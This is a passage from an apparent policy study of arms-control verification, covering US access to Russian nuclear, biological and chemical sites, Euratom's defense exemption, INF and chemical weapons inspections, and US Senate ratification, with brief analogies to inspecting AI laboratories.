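In the uranium trade, money and access were even more closely linked. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian weapons, to be diluted for power reactors. As the buyer, it could reasonably ask where the uranium came from. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) describes how the two governments negotiated access and monitoring measures to go with the purchase. The Americans kept a monitoring office at Novouralsk, a Russian enrichment city, until October 2012. They closed it early because unattended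 instruments could do the work, according to the Belfer Center's *Russia in Review* (2012).

### The sites that stayed closed

If money bought access, more money should have opened more sensitive sites. For a 2003 report, GAO auditors counted what the Americans had been able to do at each kind of site, which allows a comparison.

| Sites or buildings in Russia, early 2003 | Total | American security work |
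|---|---|---|
| Warhead sites where the Russian Navy asked for help | 36 | First round of improvements at 33 |
| Buildings at civilian and naval fuel sites | 110 | Finished at 85 |
| Buildings in the nuclear weapons complex | 133 | Finished at 14, no access to 98 |
| Warhead storage locations under the Defense Ministry | 52 | Fencing delivered, but no full Pentagon security system at any |
| Biological sites with joint research projects | 49 | Installed at 2 |
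| Chemical weapons depots | 7 | Under way at 2 |

The weapons complex held most of Russia's estimated 600 tons of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium. Four of its sites assembled and dismantled warheads, and by January 2003 American work had not begun at any of them. Russian officials told GAO's auditors that they were very unlikely ever to admit Americans to the most sensitive areas. At Snezhinsk, a weapons laboratory, the Energy Department had spent about $1 million on a building that its staff had never entered. The atomic energy ministry used a September 2001 agreement, which was meant to improve access, to keep the auditors out of two sites because their names were not on the list.

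Russia's Defense Ministry was willing to forgo a lot of American money to keep Americans away from its warhead storage sites. Late in 1997 the Pentagon began delivering 123 kilometers of perimeter fencing for the sites, but by the spring of 2002 the Russians had installed only 42. They lacked the money to hire experienced contractors, and the Pentagon would not pay for the installation unless its people could visit. The ministry was forgoing about $80 million of work, at the Pentagon's estimate of $1 million a kilometer. The ministry signed a limited access agreement in February 2003, more than seven years after the talks began.

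The Russian Navy, by contrast, asked for help and let Americans into most of its warhead sites. American officials suggested that the Navy was more comfortable with the Energy Department's civilian teams than the Defense Ministry was with Pentagon officers, or that Russian law treated the ministry's storage sites as more secret. Access to the chemical depots was good because Russia had declared its stockpile under the Chemical Weapons Convention and international inspectors were already visiting, which had little to do with money. The table lists few depots because the Pentagon chose to concentrate on the two that held portable nerve-agent shells.

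The United States set some of the limits. In 2002 it suspended new projects for about eight months after declining to certify that Russia was complying with arms control agreements. In January 2003 it stopped most security aid to sites that handled deployed warheads, because the aid might have improved Russia's ability to use those warheads.

Access later widened, even though Russia was richer by 2007 than it had been in 2002. GAO reported in 2007 that the two American departments had finished work at 62 of 97 planned warhead sites, though they still had no agreement on return visits to 44 sites to check whether the equipment was being maintained. If poverty had been the main reason Russia opened its warhead sites, access should have narrowed as the country grew richer.

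### The store at Mayak

The longest dispute was over a storage facility for weapons plutonium and uranium at Mayak, a nuclear complex in the Urals. After the Soviet collapse, Russian officials said a shortage of secure storage might slow the dismantling of warheads. American agencies could not confirm the shortage, but the Pentagon agreed in 1992 to help design the facility and in 1993 to help build it. The Pentagon wanted assurance that the stored material was secure, would not be used in new weapons, and had come from dismantled warheads.

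In January 1996 Russia's atomic energy minister promised "joint accountability and transparency measures". GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999) describes the terms negotiators had drafted three years later. American monitors would inspect the store six times a year and copy data from the sensors that tracked each container. Once a year they could choose up to 120 storage shafts at random, check the tags on the containers against the records and scan one container from each shaft. Russia would also pledge not to remove material, except in an emergency, without first negotiating assurances that the material would not go into weapons. These generous terms would have answered the first two American questions.

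The third question was the difficult one. Russian negotiators would let the Americans check whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, but not measure its shape, which could show that it had been part of a bomb. Russian workers would reshape every piece before it left for Mayak. The stated reason was to keep design information from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was then discussing with both governments how it might check material from warheads. When the Americans asked to take measurements at the reshaping plant, the Russians refused, both because of what the visitors might learn and because no American money was being spent there. The second reason follows the logic of the audit clause. Pentagon officials then planned to offer help with preparing and transporting the plutonium, at an estimated cost of $223 million for the first 50 tons, on condition that the Americans could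 take the measurements.

In 1996 the Pentagon capped its share of the storage facility's cost at half, or $275 million. By 1999 it expected to pay $413 million, about 90 percent of the cost of a facility half the planned size, because Russia had almost stopped contributing. Russia made no concession on the origin of the plutonium in return. In May 2002 it began allowing only ten Americans connected with the project into the region at a time, which delayed the construction engineers.

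The store began accepting material on 11 July 2006. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006), a website that tracks the Russian arsenal, reported no sign that the two governments had settled the question of transparency and raised the possibility that Washington had given up. The head of Russia's atomic energy agency, Alexander Rumyantsev, had cut the amount of plutonium planned for the store from 50 tons to about 25 on his own authority. According to the Norwegian environmental group Bellona, he was technically free to do so because the governments had never signed an agreement on the store's final form.

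The Pentagon defended the project by arguing that securing the plutonium mattered most, and that the store would do this wherever the metal came from. That is a fair answer, but it also explains why the Americans had so little leverage. The United States wanted the plutonium secured at least as much as Russia needed the money. An American threat to stop building was therefore not very credible, and it became less so with every $100 million spent.

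### Biological laboratories

The secret Soviet biological weapons program, which broke the 1972 convention, had employed 60,000 people at more than 50 sites. President Boris Yeltsin confirmed its existence in 1992. That September, senior American, British and Russian officials met in Moscow and agreed to the terms published in the State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992). American and British experts could visit any non-military biological site in Russia at any time, take samples, interview staff and make recordings, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. Comparable visits to American and British sites would follow the first visits to Russia. For military laboratories, the governments agreed only to set up working groups to discuss visits "on a reciprocal basis".

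Russia was not paid for this access, so the leverage was diplomatic. A senior American official quoted in Dybvik's *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (1992) said the Russians understood that their conduct would affect other agreements, including START. The official added that Washington's willingness to receive Russian visitors at its civilian laboratories in return depended on a "positive outcome" of the visits to Russia.

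The experts visited five non-military Russian sites between November 1992 and January 1994, according to a ministerial answer in the British parliamentary record, Hansard (1994). Russian teams made return visits to American and British sites early in 1994. Then the process stalled over military laboratories. According to a later answer in Hansard, the working group met only twice, in London in April 1994 and in Moscow that September, and discussed a "rules of the road" document for military visits. No such visits followed. Moscow complained of unequal treatment, and the order of visits set in 1992 gave it some grounds. Washington and London could answer that only Russia had just admitted to running an illegal program.

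The Pentagon returned to the laboratories in 1998, this time with money for locks, fences and cameras, and had little more success. The Russian Health Ministry kept it out of five institutes. Pentagon officials thought the ministry feared that accepting the aid would amount to admitting that the institutes had made weapons. If they were right, money could not have bought access, because the ministry's objection was to accepting it.

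### The end of the umbrella agreement

The 1992 agreement was to last seven years. The two governments extended it in 1999 and again in 2006, with difficulty. Russia wanted changes to the clauses on tax, liability and immunities, but according to a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government, neither side had lost interest in the work itself.

On 10 October 2012 the Russian Foreign Ministry announced that it would not accept another extension of the Nunn-Lugar agreement on the old terms. It said that the American proposal did not match Russian ideas about cooperation and that a "more modern legal framework" was needed. The newspaper Kommersant had reported that day, citing American officials, that their Russian counterparts no longer needed the financial help and were stressing the protection of state secrets. RIA Novosti covered the story in *Russia Walks Out of Nunn-Lugar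 Agreement*. The Washington Examiner's *Russia says no to US-funded disarmament effort* noted that Russian commanders had long complained that the program gave Americans too much access to weapons sites and information about military technology.

Lugar said that officials he had met in Moscow that August wanted to amend the agreement, not end the program. An American specialist told Bellona (2012) that one sticking point may have been the clause that made Russia responsible for accidents. The agreement expired in June 2013. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Sun Sets on Nunn-Lugar in Russia* (2013) reported that a narrower one replaced it.

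The bargaining-power view explains this sequence well, although the timing fits only loosely. Russia was no longer poor in 2006, when it paid off its remaining Soviet-era debt to Western governments early, yet it extended the agreement that summer. Its recovery would have allowed it to refuse some years before it did. The complaints about liability and secrecy were also old, but Russian officials had tolerated these problems while they needed the money and for some time afterwards.

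### Whether fear of loose weapons explains it better

Another reading of the program is that the two governments cooperated because both were frightened. In January 1992 Yeltsin and the British prime minister, John Major, declared that any spread of weapons of mass destruction carried serious risks, and promised to stop the transfer of technology and expert knowledge (*Mr Major's Joint Declaration with the Russian Federation*, John Major Archive, 1992). Nunn and Lugar attribute the program's success to a common set of objectives. After the attacks of September 2001, Russian generals asked for help in moving warheads to safer stores. Presidents of both countries backed the work for twenty years while they quarreled over much else, according to the website Russia Matters.

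Russia's own interest in securing and dismantling its weapons explains some things that money does not. The Russian Navy asked for help because it had warheads it wanted to protect. Access to warhead sites grew after 2003, when Russia was less poor and terrorism had become a bigger worry. In October 2012 the Russian government was already looking for money in its budget to continue the dismantling without the Americans, so it still thought the work worth doing.

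Fear of theft gives a country reason to improve its own security, but not necessarily to admit foreign inspectors. Russia accepted American auditors because they came with American money. Once it could pay for the security work itself, it continued the work and ended most of the audits. Shared danger therefore explains the program's aims better than it explains the inspections. Neither the United States nor China needs the other's money to guard its AI laboratories, so a shared fear of stolen models would probably lead each to improve its own security rather than accept inspections.

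Even at its weakest, Russia also refused some access no matter what the United States offered. In the late 1990s it could not pay its half of the cost of a plutonium storage facility, but it still would not let the Americans who were paying see the shape of the plutonium.

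## The view that great powers opened only what they could afford to show

The Russian government let Americans pay for a plutonium store at Mayak but would not let them see the shape of the plutonium. On the exemption view, great powers generally behave this way. They decide beforehand which programs no foreigner will enter, then accept intrusive visits everywhere else and lose very little by them. The best support for this view is Euratom, whose inspectors have worked in France since the late 1950s and worked in Britain for 47 years without any right to follow plutonium into a bomb. Two episodes from the 1980s also support it, in which the United States demanded very wide inspection and then narrowed the demand after Moscow accepted it.

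### The French condition

In 1955 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg began to negotiate an atomic energy community and a common market. France wanted the atomic community most, because its nuclear ambitions exceeded its means. Skogmar (1999), in *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957*, puts the French program at about a tenth of the size of Britain's and a hundredth of America's. The French government had allowed secret studies of a nuclear weapon at the end of 1954 and set aside secret funds in May 1955. If its neighbors shared the cost of civil research, France could spend more of its own money on its military program, according to CVCE's *Euratom* (2012), a short history from a Luxembourg research center.

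West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and it wanted Euratom to inspect all nuclear work in every member state. Deschamps's *Euratom and France's military plans* recounts that German officials feared France would plead military secrecy to escape checks that its partners had to accept. Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, proposed that members make no nuclear weapons for several years. French ministers chose to read this as a promise not to test one for four or five years, which would not delay their program because they would have no weapon ready before then. With that assurance, the National Assembly backed Euratom in July 1956 by 332 votes to 181. In October the defense minister, Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, wrote to the prime minister, Guy Mollet, that the treaty had to leave France able to make nuclear weapons, according to CVCE.

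Mollet met the German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, in Paris in early November, at the height of the Suez crisis. Adenauer wanted the common market, so he agreed that France could continue research that would let it explode a weapon in four years. By January 1957 he had also accepted that inspectors would stay out of all defense facilities. The six governments signed the treaty on 25 March. Skogmar points out that the result was unequal, because France could look into Germany's whole nuclear industry while Germany could look into only the part of France's that the French chose to call civil. France exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

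American officials pressed for strong controls and had fuel to offer in return. In February 1956 President Eisenhower set aside 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for civil programs abroad, though he would not share the technology for enriching uranium. In May his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, let the six governments know that American cooperation would depend on Euratom having as much authority over nuclear fuel as an owner would have. American officials also disliked the French weapons program, but they did not make ending it a condition. Their main concern was Germany. Skogmar concludes that Euratom's lasting effect was to help keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. The focus on Germany explains why the treaty survived such a large exemption. The other governments worried most about German plutonium, and Germany had no use for the defense clause because it had renounced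 nuclear weapons.

The Europeans also refused to let the United States treat them as inferiors. The United States normally sent its own inspectors to check the fuel it supplied. In May 1958 Dulles told the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission that Euratom would break off talks if Washington insisted on this (*Letter From Secretary of State Dulles*). He wrote that the new community needed equal status and so could not accept outside inspection until the major powers did. He also thought it politically impossible to open European plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), because its teams might include Soviet and East European inspectors. The United States settled for helping Euratom set up its own inspection system and for a right to satisfy itself that the system worked.

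### Where the inspectors stop

In the civil nuclear industry, Euratom's inspectors had stronger powers than any the United States and the Soviet Union granted each other. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), which differs little from the original, requires anyone who runs a plant that produces, separates or uses nuclear material to declare the plant's basic technical characteristics to the European Commission. Operators must also keep accounts of the material, including any that they transport. The Commission must consult a government only before an inspector's first assignment in its country. Inspectors have access "at all times" to all the places, records and people that their checks require. Government officials may accompany them but may not delay them.

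If an operator refuses entry, the Commission can ask the president of the European Court of Justice for an order, and he must decide within three days. In an emergency the Commission can issue the order itself and seek his approval afterwards. It can also punish a company that breaks the rules, with penalties ranging from a warning to taking away its nuclear material.

Two articles limit these powers. Under Article 77 the Commission checks that nobody diverts material from its "intended uses as declared by the users". That wording allows users to declare a military use, so inspectors check whether the declaration is true, not whether the use is peaceful. Article 84 exempts material meant for defense once workers have begun to process it specially for that purpose, and also after they have placed it in a military establishment under an operational plan. Because the exemption depends on the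 stage the material has reached, the same plutonium can be under inspection one day and exempt the next.

Suppose, using invented figures, that spent fuel containing 100 kilograms of plutonium arrives at a civil reprocessing plant. Chemists dissolve the fuel, measure the plutonium in the first tank and separate it. They put 99.2 kilograms into a store and find 0.5 in the waste, which leaves 0.3 kilograms unaccounted for. If errors in the scales and samples could explain a gap of that size, the inspector has no evidence that anyone has taken plutonium. He also compares the operator's reports with the stock. When the plutonium goes on to a fuel factory, he can compare the amount sent with the amount received, and he can keep tracking it this way until a reactor burns it.

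Now suppose the government wants 10 of those kilograms for weapons. The operator records that they have left for defense use, and the inspector loses the right to follow them once the special processing begins. His accounts still balance because he knows how many kilograms left.

A plant that handles civil and military fuel in the same tanks is harder to inspect. If the inspector measures everything, he learns how much plutonium the armed forces are getting and can estimate how many bombs they could make. If he measures only the civil share, he has to trust the operator's division of the total, and a loss from one share could be hidden in the other. A data center that ran commercial and military AI on the same chips would pose a similar problem.

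### Britain inside Euratom and outside it

Britain already had nuclear weapons when it joined Euratom in January 1973. In March 1983 an energy minister, John Moore, told Parliament that all of Britain's civil nuclear installations had been subject to Euratom safeguards since it joined (Hansard 1983). In December 1984 another energy minister, Alastair Goodlad, said that Euratom regularly inspected the civil facilities, except for the mixed civil and military plants at Springfields and Sellafield (Hansard 1984). The two answers are compatible if Moore did not count a mixed plant as a civil one. The exceptions were important because Springfields made reactor fuel and Sellafield separated plutonium from used reactor fuel. Almost twelve years after Britain joined, the Commission was still considering British proposals for inspecting the two plants.

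The exemption did not last in that form. By 2017 Euratom's inspectors were at Sellafield about three weeks in every four, according to the UK government's *Euratom Exit Factsheet* (2017). It probably helped that Britain announced in 1995 that it had stopped producing material for weapons, which left the government less to protect. Euratom carried out some 220 inspections across the country in 2014, taking about 1,000 days of inspectors' time.

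A court case over a small reactor also widened the defense exemption. From 1962 to 1996 the Ministry of Defence ran a reactor called Jason at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich for nuclear submarine training and research. When it closed, the Commission asked for data on the disposal of its radioactive waste, under an article meant to protect neighboring countries from contamination. Britain refused, arguing that the treaty covered only civil uses. The court's advocate general, who gives the judges an independent opinion, advised them to rule against Britain, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The court ruled for Britain on 12 April 2005, in a case listed by InforMEA (2005), a United Nations portal on environmental law.

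According to InforMEA's summary, the judges reasoned that the common market treaty, signed on the same day, contained special exceptions for national defense and the Euratom treaty did not, so the governments had never meant the Euratom treaty to cover military activities. This fits awkwardly with Article 84, which would hardly be necessary if the treaty already excluded everything military. The ruling concerned waste, not safeguards, and it left the Commission a possible route to the data through another treaty power, which would have needed the support of member governments, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Still, Britain had gone to court over Jason, a training reactor that it had already shut down and that can have had few secrets left, so it was defending the principle that the treaty did not reach military activities.

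France, Britain and the United States also accepted some inspection by the IAEA. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, only states without nuclear weapons must accept the agency's safeguards on all their civil nuclear material. Governments such as West Germany's complained that inspectors would burden their industries while American and British competitors worked undisturbed. In December 1967 the United States and Britain responded by offering to open their own civil plants, with exceptions for national security. France later agreed to safeguards only on material it chose to designate. According to *BREXATOM* (Sudakovova, 2019), the British agreement of 1978 was the first to take effect, and such agreements cover only the facilities a government allows. All five recognized nuclear-weapon states, including China, have concluded such an agreement.

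Moore told Parliament that Britain's offer was meant to encourage other countries to join the treaty by showing them that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. It was not intended to assure other governments that civil material would stay out of British weapons. Britain could withdraw material for national security reasons if it notified the inspectors, except where a supplier had restricted the material to civil use. Moore added that Britain had never withdrawn plutonium from its commercial power stations, but that it had exported plutonium to the United States under a 1959 defense agreement, before any of these safeguards applied. By 2017 the withdrawals had fallen to small quantities for uses such as calibrating instruments.

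When Britain left Euratom, its regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, took over the routine checks, and a new agreement with the IAEA took effect on 31 December 2020. The *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (IAEA, 2021) keeps the purpose and exceptions of the old one. Britain gives the agency a list of facilities, and the agency selects some to inspect. Britain may remove a facility from the list at any time for national security reasons if it gives notice. It can also object to individual inspectors and require them to study sensitive design information on British premises. Euratom's inspectors had not needed British consent after their first assignment, and they could turn to a court. Sudakovova cites a lawyer, Silke Goldberg, who attributes Britain's exit from Euratom to reluctance to accept a foreign institution's jurisdiction.

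Euratom therefore supports the exemption view, with a qualification. France would sign only if it kept the option to build weapons, and Britain kept inspectors from its mixed plants for more than a decade. But the civil inspections were thorough, and in Britain they expanded as the military need for secrecy declined.

### When Moscow accepted

In the 1980s the United States twice proposed inspections with almost no exemptions. On 12 March 1987 its delegation to the talks on intermediate-range missiles presented detailed terms, including short-notice inspections of every declared facility and of suspicious undeclared sites, and continuous monitoring of some declared facilities. Later that month Soviet officials said they would accept inspection anywhere at any time, and on 22 July Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban on the missiles.

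A month later Washington changed its terms. According to Dewey, who wanted more inspection, inspectors would now make short-notice visits only to a handful of facilities chosen in advance, none of them in Europe. Washington had also dropped its demand for continuous monitoring of missile plants.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history of the talks gives two reasons why the United States abandoned inspections of suspect sites. It had proposed them for a treaty that would have let each side keep missiles carrying a total of 100 warheads, and it reconsidered when the treaty became a complete ban. It also had to weigh the benefit of inspections against letting Soviet inspectors into sensitive American facilities and private property. The first reason is reasonable, because under a ban an illegal missile could no longer pass as a permitted one. But a ban could still be evaded with a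 hidden force, so the second reason probably mattered too.

Although the United States gave up the right to inspect anywhere, it pressed for more access at declared sites that autumn and got thorough inspection of them. Soviet negotiators wanted inspectors only to count the missiles they were shown, and resisted inspections at short notice. The Americans insisted on inspections with only a few hours' warning and on the right to look inside any structure that could hide a banned missile, and Moscow agreed to both. In October the Soviet side itself revived the idea of monitoring missile plants. The final treaty also let Soviet inspectors visit American bases in five European countries.

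The United States made a similar retreat over chemical weapons, but it took seven years. In April 1984 Vice President George Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva under which inspectors could demand entry to any government-owned site. Soviet diplomats objected that this would open nearly every Soviet factory, because the state owned them, but spare privately owned American ones. Many officials in Washington had also objected, fearing what Soviet inspectors might see at secret American sites. In August 1987 Shevardnadze announced that the Soviet Union would accept challenge inspections without a right of refusal. In 1991 the United States proposed weaker rules, under which the host could negotiate how much inspectors saw inside a site.

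Supporters of the exemption view will suspect that the Americans had counted on a refusal both times, and the internal objections of 1984 make that suspicion reasonable. But a government can also make an offer in good faith without working out what it would mean at home, and several governments worked that out only in the practice inspections of the late 1980s. The retreat on chemical weapons was also incomplete, because under the convention signed in 1993 a government can restrict what challenge inspectors see but cannot simply refuse them.

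### The reply from the missile plants

The obvious reply to the exemption view is that the INF and START treaties opened places where the two countries made or kept their current weapons. Americans checked every new SS-25 that left Votkinsk, and under START each side counted the warheads on the other's missiles. If a core program means the weapons a country relies on for its defense, these were core programs, so the claim that great powers never open them is wrong.

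Defenders of the view can answer that the exemption had only moved. The Americans at Votkinsk stayed outside the fence, and START inspectors saw warheads under covers. Under the INF Treaty each side removed the nuclear device and the guidance system from a missile before destroying the rest, so both governments kept the most secret part of every missile they gave up. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, one American concern was that warhead destruction would be very hard to verify. Neither treaty took inspectors into a plant that built nuclear warheads.

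That answer is accurate, but it defines an exemption so broadly that any limit on inspectors would confirm the view. It matters more whether the closed area held what the agreement was supposed to control. Under the INF Treaty it did not, because the two countries had agreed to eliminate missiles, and inspectors could see that a missile was gone without learning how its warhead worked. In Euratom's case it did, if the aim was to stop plutonium from reaching weapons, as the Germans had wanted in 1956. France secured its exemption by changing the aim, so that inspectors checked declared uses instead. The exemption view therefore explains what governments agree to control better than it explains why they let inspectors check it.

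## Consent at home: the chemical industry and the US Senate

France and Britain could keep foreigners out of their weapons plants because the state owned the plants. The missile treaties also dealt mostly with military sites. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a paper by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, counts only two company-run American plants that Soviet teams could inspect under the INF Treaty. The chemical treaty reached much further into private business. The United States had about 20,000 chemical plants, roughly a third of the world's capacity. A president could sign the treaty, but he needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify it and a law passed by both houses to make companies comply.

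The five explanations mostly assume that a government can give inspectors access to whatever it chooses. The chemical treaty tests whether a bargain between governments is enough, or whether the outcome also depends on the inspected firms and legislators. The same question would arise over AI, because private companies own most of the advanced systems.

### A challenge inspection, clause by clause

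Article IX of the convention, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, sets out who may demand a challenge inspection and who may stop it. Any member government may request one at any place, declared or undeclared, on another member's territory or under its control. Companies, private groups and the staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have no such right. Governments are supposed to try writing to each other first, which gives the suspected government ten days to answer, but the accuser can skip this step.

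The request goes to the OPCW's director-general and to its Executive Council, a committee of 41 member governments. The inspection goes ahead unless, within twelve hours, three-quarters of all Council members, or 31 governments, vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. No single government has the veto that Stalin wanted in 1946.

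The annex *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the rest of the procedure. The director-general chooses an inspection team with no nationals of either country. The accusing government may send an observer. The accused government may refuse to admit the observer, but the final report will record the refusal.

The accused government gets at least twelve hours' notice before the team lands. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006), which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote for companies, gives the deadline for each later step. The table compares the quickest case with the slowest.

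| Step (hours after the team lands) | Declared plant | Undeclared site with a disputed boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts start recording vehicles that leave | 12 | 12 |
| Inspectors reach the site and watch the exits | 24 | 36 |
| The two sides settle the boundary | 24 | 108 |
| Inspection begins | 27 | 108 |
| Inspection ends | 111 | 192 |

The host government may reject the boundary that the accuser drew, but its own boundary must enclose all of the accuser's, so a dispute only gains it time. Nobody has to record traffic at the gates until 24 hours after the first notice. Inspectors might not arrive until 48 hours after the notice, and might not get inside for five days. While they wait, they can film the exits, check trucks, and sample air and soil along the fence, but they cannot search people or private cars on the way out. A government could remove documents or shells in that time, but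 cleaning every trace of nerve agent from a production line would be harder.

Once the team is inside, the rules on managed access apply. If the accuser suspects that nerve agent is stored in a hangar where an air force keeps a secret aircraft, the hosts can cover the aircraft, log off the computers, remove papers and admit one inspector instead of the whole team. They can limit the results of any chemical analysis to whether listed agents or their breakdown products are present, a restriction similar to the information barriers designed for warheads. On a large base, they can ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings and keep the others closed.

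In return they must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that whatever they covered is unrelated to the accusation, perhaps by lifting part of the cover or letting an inspector look in from the door. They may protect national security, but not to hide a violation. They may also take account of constitutional rules on property and searches, which mattered a good deal in Washington. Governments had worked out many of these methods in practice inspections in the late 1980s.

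The inspectors have 84 hours. Their report must describe what they found and how much access they got. The Council then considers whether anyone broke the convention, whether the request fell within its scope and whether the accuser abused its right to ask.

### Why the chemical makers wanted the treaty

After the First World War, American firms that had made poison gas lobbied successfully against the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned its use, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975. By then, public anger over napalm and Agent Orange, the herbicide used in Vietnam, had shown chemical companies that military work could damage their reputations. The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose members owned more than 90 percent of American chemical production capacity, endorsed a ban on chemical weapons in 1978. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, it did so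 because its members no longer made such weapons and had no sales to lose, because opposing a ban would look terrible, and because it preferred to help write the rules rather than leave them to diplomats.

The companies helped the negotiators. Executives from ten large firms met regularly with American officials, and from 1989 an international industry group met the negotiators in Geneva. Their most surprising proposal came in June 1991, when the CMA and its foreign counterparts asked for more inspections. The draft then covered plants that handled chemicals with both civil and military uses, and most of those were in Western countries. The companies suggested random inspections of every plant able to make chemical weapons or their ingredients. Each factory would then rarely be inspected, and foreign competitors would share the burden. The negotiators widened the rules, though not as far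 as the companies had asked. Chemical firms seem to have cared about equal treatment among rivals at least as much as governments did over missiles.

Fred Webber, the CMA's president, told senators in 1997 that the industry had helped develop the inspection and record-keeping rules and had put them to "live-fire tests over and over again", according to *Industry, business support CWC*, a sheet from the White House's campaign for ratification. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration also tested its declaration forms on companies and revised them after comments from the CMA.

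The companies also had a commercial reason to support the convention, which restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it. Clinton (1997) warned that staying out could cost American exporters hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. Senator Joseph Biden pointed out that the Reagan and Bush administrations had insisted on these restrictions. The risk of lost sales helps explain why the industry lobbied so hard in 1997, but not why it had backed a ban since 1978, long before the treaty existed.

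In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment described the chemical industry's support for the treaty as conditional on careful inspection procedures, though ICCA, the international association of chemical makers, claimed in 2008 that the treaty had always had the industry's "full and unconditional support". The Office warned of a political backlash if companies found the rules too burdensome. It also noted that American negotiators talked a great deal about trade secrets, although their larger problem was protecting military and intelligence sites from spies. So the firms shaped the routine inspections of their own plants, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had more influence on the limits on challenge inspections.

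### Seventy-four votes and twenty-eight conditions

President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in 1993, and it remained there for three and a half years. In March 1997, a CMA executive said that whenever he lobbied a senator for the treaty, the senator was surprised that the chemical industry supported it, according to *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997), a report for the government's information agency.

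Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, led the opposition. At a hearing on 15 April he said that the CMA represented just 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 and perhaps 8,000. He argued that small firms, unlike big ones, could not cope with the paperwork. He also warned that inspectors from Iran or China might demand an American company's records without the criminal warrant that an American policeman would need. Biden replied that, under the treaty's thresholds, about 2,000 companies would have obligations and nine in ten of them would only fill in a short form. He said routine inspections would fall mainly on 11 facilities that handled actual weapons agents, fewer than 35 that handled their direct ingredients and about 100 large producers of more common chemicals. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997)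 records the exchange. Biden's numbers were better supported, since the forms existed and anyone could read the thresholds, but Helms was right that the CMA did not represent every firm the treaty affected.

The opponents' other arguments concerned foreign governments. The National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative group, pointed out in its April 1997 paper *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* that Iran, Syria, North Korea and Libya had not joined, and predicted that Russia would not ratify without billions in American aid. It also complained that the treaty did not prohibit phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, both used in the First World War. That was misleading, because the treaty bans both gases as weapons and allows companies to make them for their large civil uses. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* objected to the treaty's article on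 peaceful cooperation in chemistry, which it called "Poison for Peace", and hinted that the CMA wanted to sell more chemicals to countries like Iran. The CMA replied that the treaty did not override American export controls. Three former secretaries of defense, among them Donald Rumsfeld, also testified against ratification.

The administration and the treaty's critics spent months bargaining over a resolution with 33 conditions and agreed on 28. Supporters called the other five "killers" because the president could not have ratified the treaty with them attached. One would have made the United States wait for Russia to ratify. On 24 April the Senate removed those five and approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. All 45 Democrats and 29 Republicans voted for it. Clinton ratified the treaty the next day, four days before it took effect.

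The resolution, passed by the U.S. Senate (1997), is nearly as long as the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*. These conditions bear most on inspection:

- If an American owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government must first get a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. For a routine inspection it needs only an administrative warrant (condition 28).
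- No sample taken in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory for analysis (condition 18).
- If an OPCW employee leaks an American company's secrets and the organization will not lift his immunity, the United States withholds half its yearly dues until the matter is settled (condition 16).
- American intelligence may go to the OPCW only under procedures that protect its sources (condition 5).
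- If the president finds persuasive evidence that another member is breaking the convention in a way that threatens American security, he must urgently seek a challenge inspection there (condition 13).

The senators who wanted warrants at home therefore wanted the inspections used abroad. Condition 28 gave Helms the warrant requirement he had demanded nine days earlier, and he still voted against the treaty. Industry support did not win over the treaty's firmest opponents, who mainly objected to arms control itself. It probably did win over enough moderate Republicans to approve the treaty, because a senator could hardly say it would ruin business when the Congressional Record listed the chemical makers' associations and the drug makers' association as supporters.

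### The law that let a president refuse

The treaty did not bind American companies until Congress passed a law to carry it out eighteen months later. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* put the Senate's rules on warrants and samples into statute. An owner may withhold consent "for any reason or no reason", and officials then ask a judge for a warrant. An FBI agent must accompany every inspection team. The Act bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from joining, which keeps a treaty visit from turning into a pollution check. A company that makes a plausible case that inspectors gave away its secrets can sue the US government, which must then disprove the claim.

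Section 307 went further than any of the 28 conditions. It allows the president to refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security. The convention contains no such right, and Moscow had accepted challenge inspections without one in 1987, eleven years before Congress passed Section 307.

Some of these exemptions do much more damage than others. The warrant rule fits the treaty, which obliges a government to give as much access as its constitution permits. It could still cause trouble, because a foreign government's suspicion may be reasonable but fall short of probable cause. If a judge refused the warrant, American officials would have to find another way to address the suspicion.

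The rule on samples is worse. If inspectors take a swab at an American plant, only American laboratories may fully examine it. The OPCW certifies the laboratories it relies on, some of them in the United States, but other governments still have to trust a laboratory in the country under suspicion. If Russia or China adopted the same rule, American officials would be unlikely to accept the results.

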